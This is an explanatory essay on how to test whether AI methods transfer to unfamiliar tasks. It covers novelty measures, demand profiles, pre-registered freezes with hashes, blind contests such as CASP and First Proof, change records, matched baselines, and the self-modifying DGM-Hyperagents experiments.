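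The test works only because real programs are longer than they need to be. Both solutions in the first example must have been longer than necessary, since 190 lines were enough for either game. So in practice the test can reject near-duplicates, but passing it is weak evidence of novelty.

The result also depends on the programming language. If the language has a built-in function for finding routes, two maze games can each call it in one line, so the count misses most of what they share. The length of a solution also doesn't reflect how hard it is to discover. ARC-AGI-3 players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves, and two games with very different solutions might reveal their goals through the same kind of clue. Finally, the test compares games with one another or with known games, so it cannot show that a model's developers never trained it on something similar.

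### Variants at increasing distance from a training example

To avoid relying on secret training data, Zhang and colleagues did some of the training themselves. Because they knew which 64 programming problems their model had just learned, they could build test problems at chosen distances from each one. They defined distance by how many of four features a variant still shares with the original: the form of the code, the story, the underlying task with its tests, and the family of algorithms. Moving from Python to C++ changes only the form of the code, and each further step changes one more feature.

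The team checked this ordering by measuring how similar the problem statements were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity to the original was 1.00 for the C++ version, 0.51 for the new story, 0.37 for a different problem from the same family and 0.35 for an unrelated problem. The last two scores are almost equal because a different problem has different text even if the same algorithm solves it. The two kinds of problem differ in their algorithms, as labels for the type of algorithm matched the original's in every case for problems from the same family but in only 17% of cases for unrelated ones.

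Comparing scores is complicated because the less familiar problems are also harder. The average contest rating, a standard measure of difficulty, rises from 1,706 for the original problems to 1,905 for the same family and 2,076 for unrelated problems. A lower score on the distant problems could therefore mean only that they were harder. Zhang and colleagues account for this by subtracting the untrained model's score on the same problems. By that measure, reinforcement learning added 8 percentage points on the same family and 12 on unrelated problems.

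The gain was slightly larger on unrelated problems than on problems from the same family, though it should have been smaller if the labels capture similarity as it affects the model's performance. This may be chance, given only 64 problems at each distance, or the families people use to sort algorithms may not reflect the similarities that affect performance. The advantage of reinforcement learning on distant problems is also less certain than the original experiment suggested. When the team trained on 256 problems instead of 64, the different training methods scored similarly on the two most distant sets.

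Even the variant closest to the training tasks can be hard for an unexpected reason. Models that had imitated Python solutions wrote C++ code that failed to compile 17.6% of the time, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Part of their drop in performance on that variant therefore came from faulty C++, and they may still have known how to solve the problems.

The first two steps in this design change the surface, and the others change the content. None of them changes the structure in the sense used above, because every problem is fully stated and requires a program that automatic tests will score. The distances are also measured only from the 64 training problems, and a contest problem unrelated to those 64 might still resemble thousands of others from the model's earlier training.

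### Demand profiles

Another approach is to rate every task on the same set of scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) introduces such a method, called ADeLe. It has 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two are volume, meaning how long the task would take a competent person, and atypicality, meaning how uncommon the task is or how unlikely it is to have appeared in places such as websites and textbooks. A separate score measures how hard it is to guess the answer.

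Having people rate thousands of questions on 18 scales would cost too much, so the team used GPT-4o, with a written guide that gave three examples for every level. It rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample and then agreed on a score for each question. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with the agreed scores, at 0.86 on average, where 1 would mean the same ordering.

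The method then estimates a model's ability on each scale. For knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues select the questions where no other demand is rated higher, and plot the model's success rate at each level of demand. They fit an S-shaped curve, which in its usual form gives the chance of success as 1/(1 + e^(−k(a − d))), where d is the demand of the question, a is the model's ability and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When demand equals ability, the chance is 50%. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should answer more than half of the questions at level 4 and fewer than half at level 5.

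Unlike a percentage score, this figure should not fall just because someone adds harder questions to the benchmark. It also comes from one model's results alone, so it does not depend on which other models are in the sample.

The team trained a separate predictor of each language model's results on new questions, using only the 18 demand ratings and the guessing score as inputs. They compared these predictors with others that worked from the text of the questions, including fine-tuned language models. On questions from the same tasks, the demand-based predictors separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternative, and their probabilities were more accurate. On tasks and whole benchmarks left out of training, they did substantially better. This is good evidence that the scales capture something general about what makes questions hard.

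Cambridge Judge Business School's summary, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), says the study's predictor can predict success even on tasks an AI model has never encountered. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the tasks left out were new to the predictor but not necessarily to the language models. The tasks came from existing benchmarks, and the models' training data may have included them. A predictor could do well on such a test even if every question were familiar to the language model.

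The method's atypicality scale addresses familiarity directly but has a similar limitation. GPT-4o guesses how common a question is, and the check compares its guesses with those of five people, but neither GPT-4o nor the people can inspect another model's training data. A question that seems unusual to them may be familiar to the model, or the reverse. People had little difficulty with Mitchell and Lewis's reordered-alphabet puzzles, but several GPT models did badly on them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised planning domains that would look like gibberish to most readers. Atypicality ratings also correlated strongly with several of the other demands, so they may partly reflect how difficult a question is.

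A result can be predictable even when the task is unfamiliar. A new board game with two sentences of rules and an obvious best move would place low demands on a model, so the method would predict success even though nobody has ever played the game. A very hard physics question from a famous textbook would place high demands on the model, and the method might predict failure even if the question had appeared many times in its training data. The current scales also cover only questions in text, and the benchmarks include few demanding items on spatial reasoning or on understanding other people's minds. Tasks in which an agent must act, discover a hidden goal or learn from unusual feedback are mostly outside their scope.

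## How can one show that the method was fixed before the tasks existed?

Dates can support a claim of transfer even when nobody can say how familiar a task is. If a team stops changing its method on 1 March and somebody else invents a board game in April, the team cannot have tailored the method to that game. This holds even if the training data are secret.

The dates show only that the developers did not prepare for this particular game. They could still have prepared for games very like it. If they had trained their model on 100,000 computer-generated board games, the April game might closely resemble some of them, as a private ARC puzzle can resemble generated ones. Checking for such resemblance requires measures of structural novelty.

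In many tests, the tasks already exist when the team freezes its method, but the organisers have kept them secret from the team. This works just as well if the secret holds, though outsiders have to trust the organisers.

### The steps of a freeze

Suppose a team claims its agent can learn any new board game. The team first records everything that could affect the result: the code, weights, prompts, tools and settings, and the time and money the agent may spend on each game. This record makes it possible to detect improvements made between then and the test. But if the agent calls a commercial model, the team can't archive the weights, and the company may change the model without renaming it.

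The team then publishes a hash of the archive, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the archive changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The team can keep its code private and still prove later that the archive existed on 1 March, if it published the hash somewhere it could not alter the date.

Recent papers show that even careful researchers can leave gaps in the evidence that a method was fixed in advance. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of figures in Norwegian law, published its main plan about 13 minutes before its first logged run, in a public archive where outsiders can check the date. The run protocol and list of models were recorded only locally, ten seconds before that run, and published later, so outsiders have to take their date on trust. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*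 (2026) describes a published hash that matched no file on disk, because someone had rebuilt the document after hashing it. Even a hash that matches doesn't fix the data and software a program uses from outside the hashed file. When the project's frozen program reran one of its own forecasts with updated files, it listed the same topics but put eight in different positions.

Freezing the scoring rule prevents a team from choosing a more lenient one after seeing the results, but it also preserves any mistakes in the rule. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, hashed the system, its rivals' commands, the data, the scorer and the hypotheses before producing any output on each test. The researchers later found that the first test's rule for matching answers was too lenient, and stopped using the numbers it produced as evidence.

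A sealed prediction also has to be specific enough to be proven wrong. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result in AI Code Review* (2026) reports that its only sealed line about a key comparison covered two different outcomes and that it set no threshold for calling two results "similar". The board-game team would do better to predict a specific result, such as at least 12 wins in 20 games against a named opponent.

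Next, outsiders write the games. If they start after the method is frozen and the developers see no drafts, the developers cannot fit the method to the games, even by accident. But the outsiders may mostly write variants of chess because chess comes to mind first, or pick games that they expect an AI to lose. Either choice would make the result a poor guide to how the method performs on new board games in general.

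The team also has to declare how many attempts the agent will get. An agent that wins one game in ten has an 88% chance of winning at least once in twenty tries, so a single recorded win is weak evidence unless the number of losses is also reported. A limit on attempts does not limit the work inside each one, since a harness can produce hundreds of candidate answers and submit only the best. This is fine if the harness chooses without human help, but the record should therefore include the budget for each attempt.

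Finally, the team releases every result. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 long-standing mathematical problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), the company had posed about 4,000 and did not say which ones the agents failed to solve. The solutions are no less valuable as mathematics without that list, but readers can't judge transfer because they can't tell whether the agents succeeded at a similar rate across mathematics or made almost no progress in some fields. Even a complete list of results can mislead if the scoring is faulty, which freezing the method does not prevent.

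### Secret games and planning domains

Some AI competitions used parts of this protocol long before language models. General Game Playing began in 2005 as a response to programs such as IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten the world chess champion but could not play draughts. Entrants had to write a program that could play games they did not know in advance. At the start of a match, a server sent each program the rules as logical sentences. For noughts and crosses, one rule would be that a player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn. The program had a fixed time to process the rules and then had to play without human help.

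The first programs mostly tried to keep many moves open for themselves and few for their opponents, and they struggled against people in a 2005 exhibition match. From 2007, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Building AI to Play by Any Rules*, entrants turned to Monte Carlo search, which plays many random games to the end and favours the moves that lead to the most wins. People had not won the exhibition again by the time of that article. *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) credits the contest with renewing interest in general approaches to problem solving.

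Monte Carlo search did well because it needs little more than the rules, which the competition supplied in full. Every game was also finite, and the players could see all the relevant information. The results are therefore good evidence that one system can play many games it has never encountered, provided someone has already described them in a language its developers know. ARC-AGI-3 removes part of that help, because its private games come without instructions.

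The International Planning Competition, which began in 1998, applies a similar idea to planners. Entrants know the language that describes actions and goals, and in recent rounds they have submitted their programs before seeing the new domains. Delfi won the 2018 track for finding optimal plans. It had a collection of existing planners and used a neural network, trained on problems from earlier domains, to choose one for each problem. Delfi won fairly in domains that were new to it, but a broad enough collection of specialized planners can succeed in new domains without any of them being very general.

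A secret domain is also hard to reuse because the organisers publish it after the contest, and language models can then learn about it in training. This may be why Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised several of the disguised competition domains in the experiment by Corrêa and colleagues.

### Overfitting to an environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, often inside a simulator that anyone can download. Designers can therefore tune their algorithm on the test environment as much as they like. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) calls the result "environment overfitting", meaning that the learning algorithm itself becomes so specialised to one environment that it does badly in others it was meant for.

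Whiteson and colleagues' extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A designer who already knows the best way to drive the car could program it in, and that agent would beat every rival that learns. Whiteson and colleagues wanted tests that would work even for a designer who cared only about the score. They did not think researchers usually cheat, but honest designers also use what they know without noticing.

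Whiteson and colleagues proposed testing agents on many environments drawn at random from a defined range. In the open version, designers know the range but not which environments the test will use. In the secret version, designers see only a few examples for tuning, and a neutral third party holds the rest. The secret version gives more protection, because designers who know the range may fit their agents to it, even if it only roughly matches the conditions they care about. However, Whiteson and colleagues expected the secret version to be practical mainly for one-off competitions, because the information has to stay hidden for as long as anyone wants to compare new agents with old ones.

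They demonstrated the open version with tile coding, a technique that divides the range of possible observations into cells so that an agent can store what it learns about each. Normally the designer has to know the range beforehand. The team compared three agents: one that worked out the range as it went along, one with a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and a "cheater" that knew the correct range each time. On each of three standard tasks, they tried 3,024 combinations of settings for each agent on 25 random variants, then ran the best combination on 100 new variants. The adaptive agent clearly beat the fixed one on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater.

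A test on a single environment would have hidden the adaptive agent's advantage, because the designer of the fixed agent could have looked up the right range and set it by hand. Whiteson and colleagues say they chose the variants to favour the adaptive agent, so the experiment supports their way of testing but is little evidence of the merits of tile coding. The new variants also came from the same range as those used for tuning, so the experiment shows transfer only to similar environments.

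Later researchers took up parts of the idea. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a program to generate levels of a platform game, CoinRun, and found that agents overfit a fixed set of training levels to a surprising extent. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) scores a learning algorithm using the one group of settings that works best across all the benchmark's environments, so designers can't choose a different learning rate for each environment.

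Bellemare and colleagues introduced the original Atari testbed in 2013 with a simple safeguard of this type. They tuned their agents on five games and then reported results on fifty others picked at random. DeepMind largely followed this approach for its 2015 Atari agent, choosing settings on a handful of games and using them on 49, though it trained a new network for each game. Researchers kept reporting scores on much the same collection, and by 2020 an agent had passed the human reference score on all 57 games then in common use. By then the test games were familiar to developers, who had seen many earlier results on them and could keep whichever ideas had worked.

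### Blind prediction of protein structures

CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have recently worked out but not published, or will soon work out. Research groups therefore cannot look up the answers. They submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the laboratory results.

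DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of the other groups. The score measures how much of the predicted structure lies close to the experimental one. This was excellent evidence that the predictions were accurate, but the team had entered the category that allows human intervention, and did intervene. They later reported improving the system until it performed equally well without them. The 2020 test was blind, but the method was not completely fixed beforehand, so the result alone could not show what the software would have achieved without human help.

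Much stronger evidence came later, when other scientists could compare AlphaFold's output with their own experiments. DeepMind released the code in 2021 and had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins by 2022. Many of the best entries in the next CASP built on AlphaFold. CASP is narrow evidence of transfer, though. The assessors report results separately for proteins that resemble no known structure, but every target belongs to the same domain.

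### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, shows how much difference it makes to freeze a method in advance. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted ten questions from their own research (*First Proof*, 2026). They had answered all ten but kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system.

The questions were new, but nothing required entrants to freeze their systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company used a model still in training. The model solved two of the problems at first and, in the company's estimation, at least three more as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after expert comments, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI acknowledged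 that this fell short of a properly controlled evaluation.

The organisers had also tried public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that these models produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten problems, but only two of the proofs were correct. OpenAI's higher number may reflect a better model, more attempts or human guidance, and the first round could not distinguish between these explanations. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that all entrants together solved at least six problems, and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done alone.

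In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system could call only models that were publicly available by 28 May. It received ten new problems, had 24 hours to produce one set of answers without further interaction, and had to log its work. The organisers then published the code, logs, answers and reports from expert referees, who did not know which system had written which proof. *Nature* called the round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

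The mathematicians had written the problems before 28 May, so this freeze depended on secrecy. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies during the project and could try their problems on AI models beforehand only through a service that kept no data. Those models solved none of the final ten, and the organisers dropped two other candidates whose answers followed quickly from published work. The ten are therefore not a random sample of research questions.

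Seven of the ten problems received an acceptable proof from at least one of the four systems. Some proofs were borderline, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five problems and the best system, ProofCouncil, with six or seven. ProofCouncil is an academic harness that combines models from several companies.

One First Proof problem had new wording but a familiar structure. Richard Schwartz had recently proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a smooth Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. He restated the question in terms of maps that stretch and shrink triangles, so that the published theorem would not apply directly. Three systems solved the new version, all by translating the published proof. Schwartz had written before the test that an AI would need either to translate that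 proof or to find its own. Abouzaid and colleagues observed that the systems generally did best on problems with a structure close to published results. But one system solved a problem about random processes in a new way that impressed the referees, so translation does not explain every success.

Five systems took part in the third round in October 2026, under similar rules except that wrong answers received negative marks. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores.

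| System | Models it used | Problems correct (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and models from Anthropic and Google | 9 |
| OpenAI's model alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Siege declined to answer five problems. The top three systems could search the web, where they could find related proofs but not the unpublished solutions. All had a single attempt, but First Proof (2026) reports that this attempt cost $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

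ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than their counterparts had in June. This is only a rough measure of progress because the problems and scoring had changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, advises against pooling the two rounds. ProofCouncil had also moved to newer models, so its two entries were different systems, each frozen for its own round.

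A set of problems loses much of its value as evidence once the answers are public. *Continual Graph Memory* tested its own harness, Ansatz, on the October problems after they were published. Ansatz worked offline, and the organisers' notes on the solutions were left out of its input, but readers have to trust that nobody used the answers to adjust it. First Proof plans to use new problems in January 2027.

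First Proof's last two rounds are strong evidence that current systems can prove new results without human help. They are weaker evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar domain, since every problem asked for a mathematical proof, which developers have trained their models to write.

### Tests after a training cutoff

It is easier to use tasks that appeared after a model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Annual contests regularly supply such tasks. In July 2025, a general-purpose model from OpenAI scored 35 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The six problems were new, but they came from the same few branches of mathematics that the Olympiad has used for decades.

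A model's training cutoff date is less reliable evidence than a hash. Developers may state the date vaguely, and *norregel* needed a special rule for such cases. Later training may use newer material, and a model with web access can look things up during the test. The cutoff also applies only to the model, so people can still write prompts or build a harness for the new task after seeing it.

The card game Slay the Spire 2 came out after the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) cites a demonstration by the business professor Ethan Mollick in which the model, working through Codex, beat one of the game's randomised daily challenges. If the cutoff is accurate, the model could not have learned this game from its training data. Because the challenge was randomised, the model was also unlikely to be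 following a guide to that exact sequence of cards and enemies.

But GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten the original Slay the Spire, which came out years earlier and has inspired a lot of written advice. In both games, the player climbs a tower, fights enemies by playing cards, and improves the deck between fights. The sequel mostly adds content, such as new cards, enemies and characters. A person who had mastered the first game would start the second with a large advantage, and the model may have had the same advantage. One successful run also leaves the failure rate unknown. To estimate how much the old game helped, an evaluator could record every attempt at the sequel and compare the results with those on an equally difficult new card game with no such predecessor.

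## How can redesign by people for each domain be ruled out?

Freezing a method before a test doesn't rule out earlier redesign for each domain. A team that freezes separate versions for chemistry, board games and mathematics can no longer adjust them to the test problems, but their success may still depend heavily on what people built into each one.

To judge how much of a method's score comes from redesign by people, outsiders need a record of what people changed for each domain. They also need to know how much those changes would have raised the score without the method.

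### Where people's knowledge enters

The most obvious way for people to adapt a method to a domain is through the prompt, which can include an expert's advice on how to solve the task. Tools can help even more, because a chemistry agent with a database of known reactions may only have to look up the answer. The encoding of the input also matters, since a language model may play a board game better from a list of pieces and squares than from a picture of the board.

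Parsing code extracts the answer from the model's output and can silently repair mistakes, for example by replacing an illegal move with a legal one. Methods that try many candidate answers also need a scoring function to pick out the promising ones, and writing a good one can take a lot of expertise. People also choose settings, such as the underlying model or the number of attempts, often after seeing practice results.

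These contributions are easy to miss in a description of a system. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, automates machine-learning research. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports an attempt to use it to study how to reduce the carbon footprint of recommendation software. The evaluators had to supply a research goal, working experiment code in a special format, code for plotting the results, some initial ideas and a template for the paper, although they had assumed that a prompt would be enough. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a later version that runs without code templates written by people. Success in a new field by that version would be better evidence of transfer than success by the original.

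Evaluators can also limit redesign by how they set up the test. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* describes Exgentic, a comparison that ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. Its organisers wrote software to connect the agents to each benchmark, but did not customise how the agents solved the tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) puts the tools for all its domains into one pool, and the agent has to find the ones it needs. People still made the tools, but they can't give the agent only the right ones for each task.

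### A change record

Suppose a team builds a harness called Draft-and-Check for programming tasks. A model drafts a program, runs it, and revises it up to five times. The team then moves the harness to three other domains and records every change the team makes to it.

| Part | Chemistry | Board games | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two pages of advice from a chemist | One sentence naming the task | One sentence naming the task |
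| Tools | Database of known reactions | Simulator that tries out moves | None added |
| Input encoding | Molecules as strings of letters | Board as a grid of letters | Unchanged |
| Output parsing | Reads solvent and temperature | Replaces illegal moves with legal ones | Unchanged |
| Scoring during revision | Formula for the expected yield | Wins in simulated games | The model grades its own proof |
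| Settings | 20 revisions, chosen after practice | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Staff time | 60 hours | 12 hours | 1 hour |

Mathematics gives the best evidence that the harness transfers, even if the score there is the lowest of the three. Success in chemistry might be due more to the chemist and the database than to the harness.

Some changes are unavoidable. Any player needs to know the state of the board, so turning the board into text gives Draft-and-Check little advantage over a rival. The chemist's advice, however, narrows down the answer itself. Many changes fall between these extremes, and people can reasonably disagree about them, as they do over harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. A record lets readers see what such disagreements are about, but it does not settle them.

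The team should also record changes it tried and dropped, and whether anyone had seen test results before making a change. If the system wrote its own chemistry prompt, the team should record that too, because writing the prompt is part of what the method can do.

### Baselines with the same customisation

Staff time is only a rough guide to how much a change helped. It is better to give a simpler method the same prompt, tools, encoding and parsing, and compare the results. Suppose the model alone solves 30% of the chemistry problems and the customised Draft-and-Check solves 70%. If the model without Draft-and-Check reaches 65% when given the same advice and database, Draft-and-Check accounts for only five of the 40 points gained. The team should also run Draft-and-Check without the customisation. If it then solves 34%, both comparisons show that the method adds four or five points and the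 customisation about 35.

The baseline also needs the same computing budget, because 20 attempts can beat one even without a clever way to choose among them. Matching the number of attempts may not be enough if some use more computing than others. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) matched its main comparisons by the amount of text the models processed and produced, giving output more weight because it costs more.

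Comparing a method with simple baselines can change the explanation for its success. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) examines methods in which language models search for better programs by repeatedly modifying existing ones. Simple baselines matched or beat these more complex methods in every domain it tested. On problems about mathematical bounds, the range of programs people let the search consider mattered far more than the search algorithm. Domain knowledge in the prompt could also make a search much more efficient, which readers might wrongly credit to the algorithm.

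### From the Darwin Gödel Machine to Hyperagents

An experiment on self-improving agents used a baseline that people had customised and tested which part of the system transferred. It builds on the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM, 2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests whether the changes help.

The DGM keeps an archive of agents, initially containing just one. In each round it selects an agent from the archive, and a language model, following a prompt the researchers wrote, studies that agent's code and its record on a task and proposes one improvement. The agent then edits its own code to make the improvement, but the language model's weights never change. The DGM tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works.

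This works well for programming because an agent that gets better at the test also gets better at editing itself. In other domains, getting better at the test may not improve that skill. For example, learning to judge research papers would not help an agent rewrite its own code. The DGM's prompt for proposing improvements was also specific to programming, and the agent could not change it.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Hyperagents*. Their system, DGM-Hyperagents, combines two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, such as deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. The meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code and can look at earlier versions and their results. The first task agent just sends the task to a language model and returns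 the answer.

The archive preserves versions that may lead to something better later. The chance of selecting an agent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where s is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores, and n is the number of working versions already made from it. An agent with a score of m and four such versions has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 0.2 lower but has none has a weight of 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to try the weaker agent. The researchers wrote this rule, and the agents could not change it in the main experiments.

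### Results in paper review and robot reward design

In paper review, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In robot reward design, it wrote a reward function, a formula that scores a robot's behaviour during training. The researchers used it to train a simulated four-legged robot. While the agents were improving, the task was to make the robot walk forward. The final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible. This calls for jumping, but a formula that simply rewards height produces a robot that stands tall and stays still.

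Zhang and colleagues also customised a version of the DGM by hand for these domains. Each system ran five times for 100 rounds on both domains together. The table gives median scores on tasks kept for the final test. For paper review, the score is the proportion of correct predictions.

| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM, built for programming | 0.0 | 0.0 |
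| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| DGM-Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |

The self-modifying system would seem to have an enormous advantage if it were not compared with the customised DGM. Its lead over that baseline is much smaller and is not statistically significant in either domain. The experiment shows that self-modification can make up for the lack of this particular customisation. With only five runs per system, however, it could have missed a real difference, so the two may not be equally good.

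The customisation was also fairly modest. The original prompt asked for a way to improve the agent's coding ability and included a software issue, a proposed fix and test results. The new one asked for a way to improve the coding agent or the task agent, and had spaces for a task description and a performance report. Its general instructions contained no advice on judging papers or training robots. Much of the original DGM's failure may therefore come from asking it to improve the wrong skill. An expert in either domain could probably have built a stronger baseline.

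Some baselines used no self-improvement. An existing hand-written paper reviewer scored 0.630, between the customised DGM and DGM-Hyperagents. On the robot test, simply rewarding height scored 0.348, the same as the customised DGM's median. DGM-Hyperagents scored only a little higher, but it almost always found reward formulas that made the robot jump, while the customised DGM often got stuck with one that made it stand.

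DGM-Hyperagents also did about as well as the original DGM in programming, the DGM's own domain. Its score on a full programming benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the DGM's rose from 0.142 to 0.307.

### Which part transferred to mathematics grading?

Zhang and colleagues kept a further domain, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, out of this optimisation. The agent receives a problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the proportion of its grades that match those of human experts.

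The researchers wanted to know whether a meta agent developed through work on papers and robots would be better at improving a mathematics grader. They introduced improvement@k to measure this. The meta agent creates up to k new task agents from a given starting agent, without changing itself. The procedure picks the new agent that does best on a separate set of validation tasks. Improvement@k is that agent's test score minus the starting agent's test score. For example, if the starting agent scores 0.20 on the test and the version picked from 50 new ones scores 0.50, improvement@50 is 0.30.

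The test used one agent from each of the five earlier runs, chosen because its successors had improved quickly on tasks involving papers and robots. These agents all scored about 0.0 on mathematics grading at first, but after 50 rounds the median improvement was 0.630. Agents from the customised DGM showed a median improvement of 0.0 in the equivalent test.

The gain could have come from either half of the program. A task agent that had learned to judge papers might already contain most of what it needed to judge proofs. To test this, the researchers repeated the 50 rounds with neither half, one half or both halves carried over, undoing all the changes to any half they didn't carry over.

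| Carried over from earlier runs | Improvement@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

This is strong evidence that the meta agent caused most of the gain. Every run with a transferred meta agent improved by at least 0.54, while only one of the ten runs without it improved that much. Nobody wrote a new improvement prompt for mathematics grading, so that kind of redesign cannot explain the difference. Component swaps like this one would be useful for testing many other claims about transfer, because the success of a whole system does not show which part caused it.

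The transferred meta agents mainly provided a head start. In a longer experiment that let the meta agents keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that started with a transferred agent reached a median score of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started with the original simple agent. The difference was not statistically significant.

### How much of the gain was learning the interface?

The first task agent did not give its answers in the required format, so the scorer counted them all as wrong. The starting scores of 0.0 are therefore not evidence that the language models knew nothing about papers or proofs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement in paper review came from learning the interface.

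A large part of the gain may come from producing answers in the right format. One version of the paper reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so about half of the papers it reviewed had been accepted. An agent that guessed in the right format would therefore score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, DGM-Hyperagents gained about 0.21 through better judgement and the customised DGM about 0.09. In mathematics, roughly a third of the solutions deserve full marks, so giving every solution 7 points would score about 0.3. The transferred meta agents did much better than that, but formatting could account for up to half of their gain.

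This also affects the explanation for the swap result. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to features the meta agents had added to themselves, such as a memory of earlier attempts and performance tracking. Some versions also checked recent results for errors before editing anything, which is useful in any domain but would be especially useful when every answer fails for the same simple reason. The swap shows that something in the meta agent transferred, but it doesn't show which of these features mattered or how much they would help once the format was right.

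A further run combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a hand-written grader that already gave answers in the right format. After 200 rounds, the score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test tasks, and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used for training and selection. These gains can't come from learning the interface, and they are much smaller than 0.630. However, a good grader has less room to improve than one that starts at zero, so the gains probably understate what the meta agent could add to a simple agent that already used the right format.

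### What people still chose

A change record for DGM-Hyperagents would be fairly short. People supplied the tasks, the scoring and the rule for selecting agents from the archive. They also chose a different language model for each kind of work: GPT-4o for reviewing papers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for writing reward functions and o4-mini for grading mathematics. Choosing o4-mini took a small amount of domain knowledge, because they picked it for the mathematical reasoning that the grading required.

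The system did the rest of the customisation itself. It added separate sections to its code for papers and robots, including a checklist of reasons to reject a paper and a list of the variables available in the robot simulator. Because the method did this redesign for each domain itself, the redesign supports the claim that the method transfers. It would count against a claim that the finished task agent is general, since much of the agent's skill is in instructions written for particular domains.

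The researchers also chose the domains. Mathematics grading was new to the agents that had worked on papers and robots, but not to the people who designed the experiment. In Chollet's terms, the test measured system-centric generalization, not the stricter, developer-aware kind. Grading a proof also resembles reviewing a paper, since both require a verdict on a technical document. The test would have been harder with a meta agent that had learned only from robots, or with a target domain that outsiders chose after the code was frozen.

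### Tests by other teams

Iacob and colleagues repeated the robot experiment with a more efficient way of searching the archive and with Nemotron 3 Ultra instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their average score was 0.306 when the practice task stayed the same and 0.365 when they gradually added a larger obstacle to the robot's path. They say their results match the original ones at about a quarter of the cost. The higher score shows that the original result does not depend on one language model, but people designed the sequence of obstacles that helped produce that score. The domain was also the same, so the experiment is a replication and not a new test of transfer.

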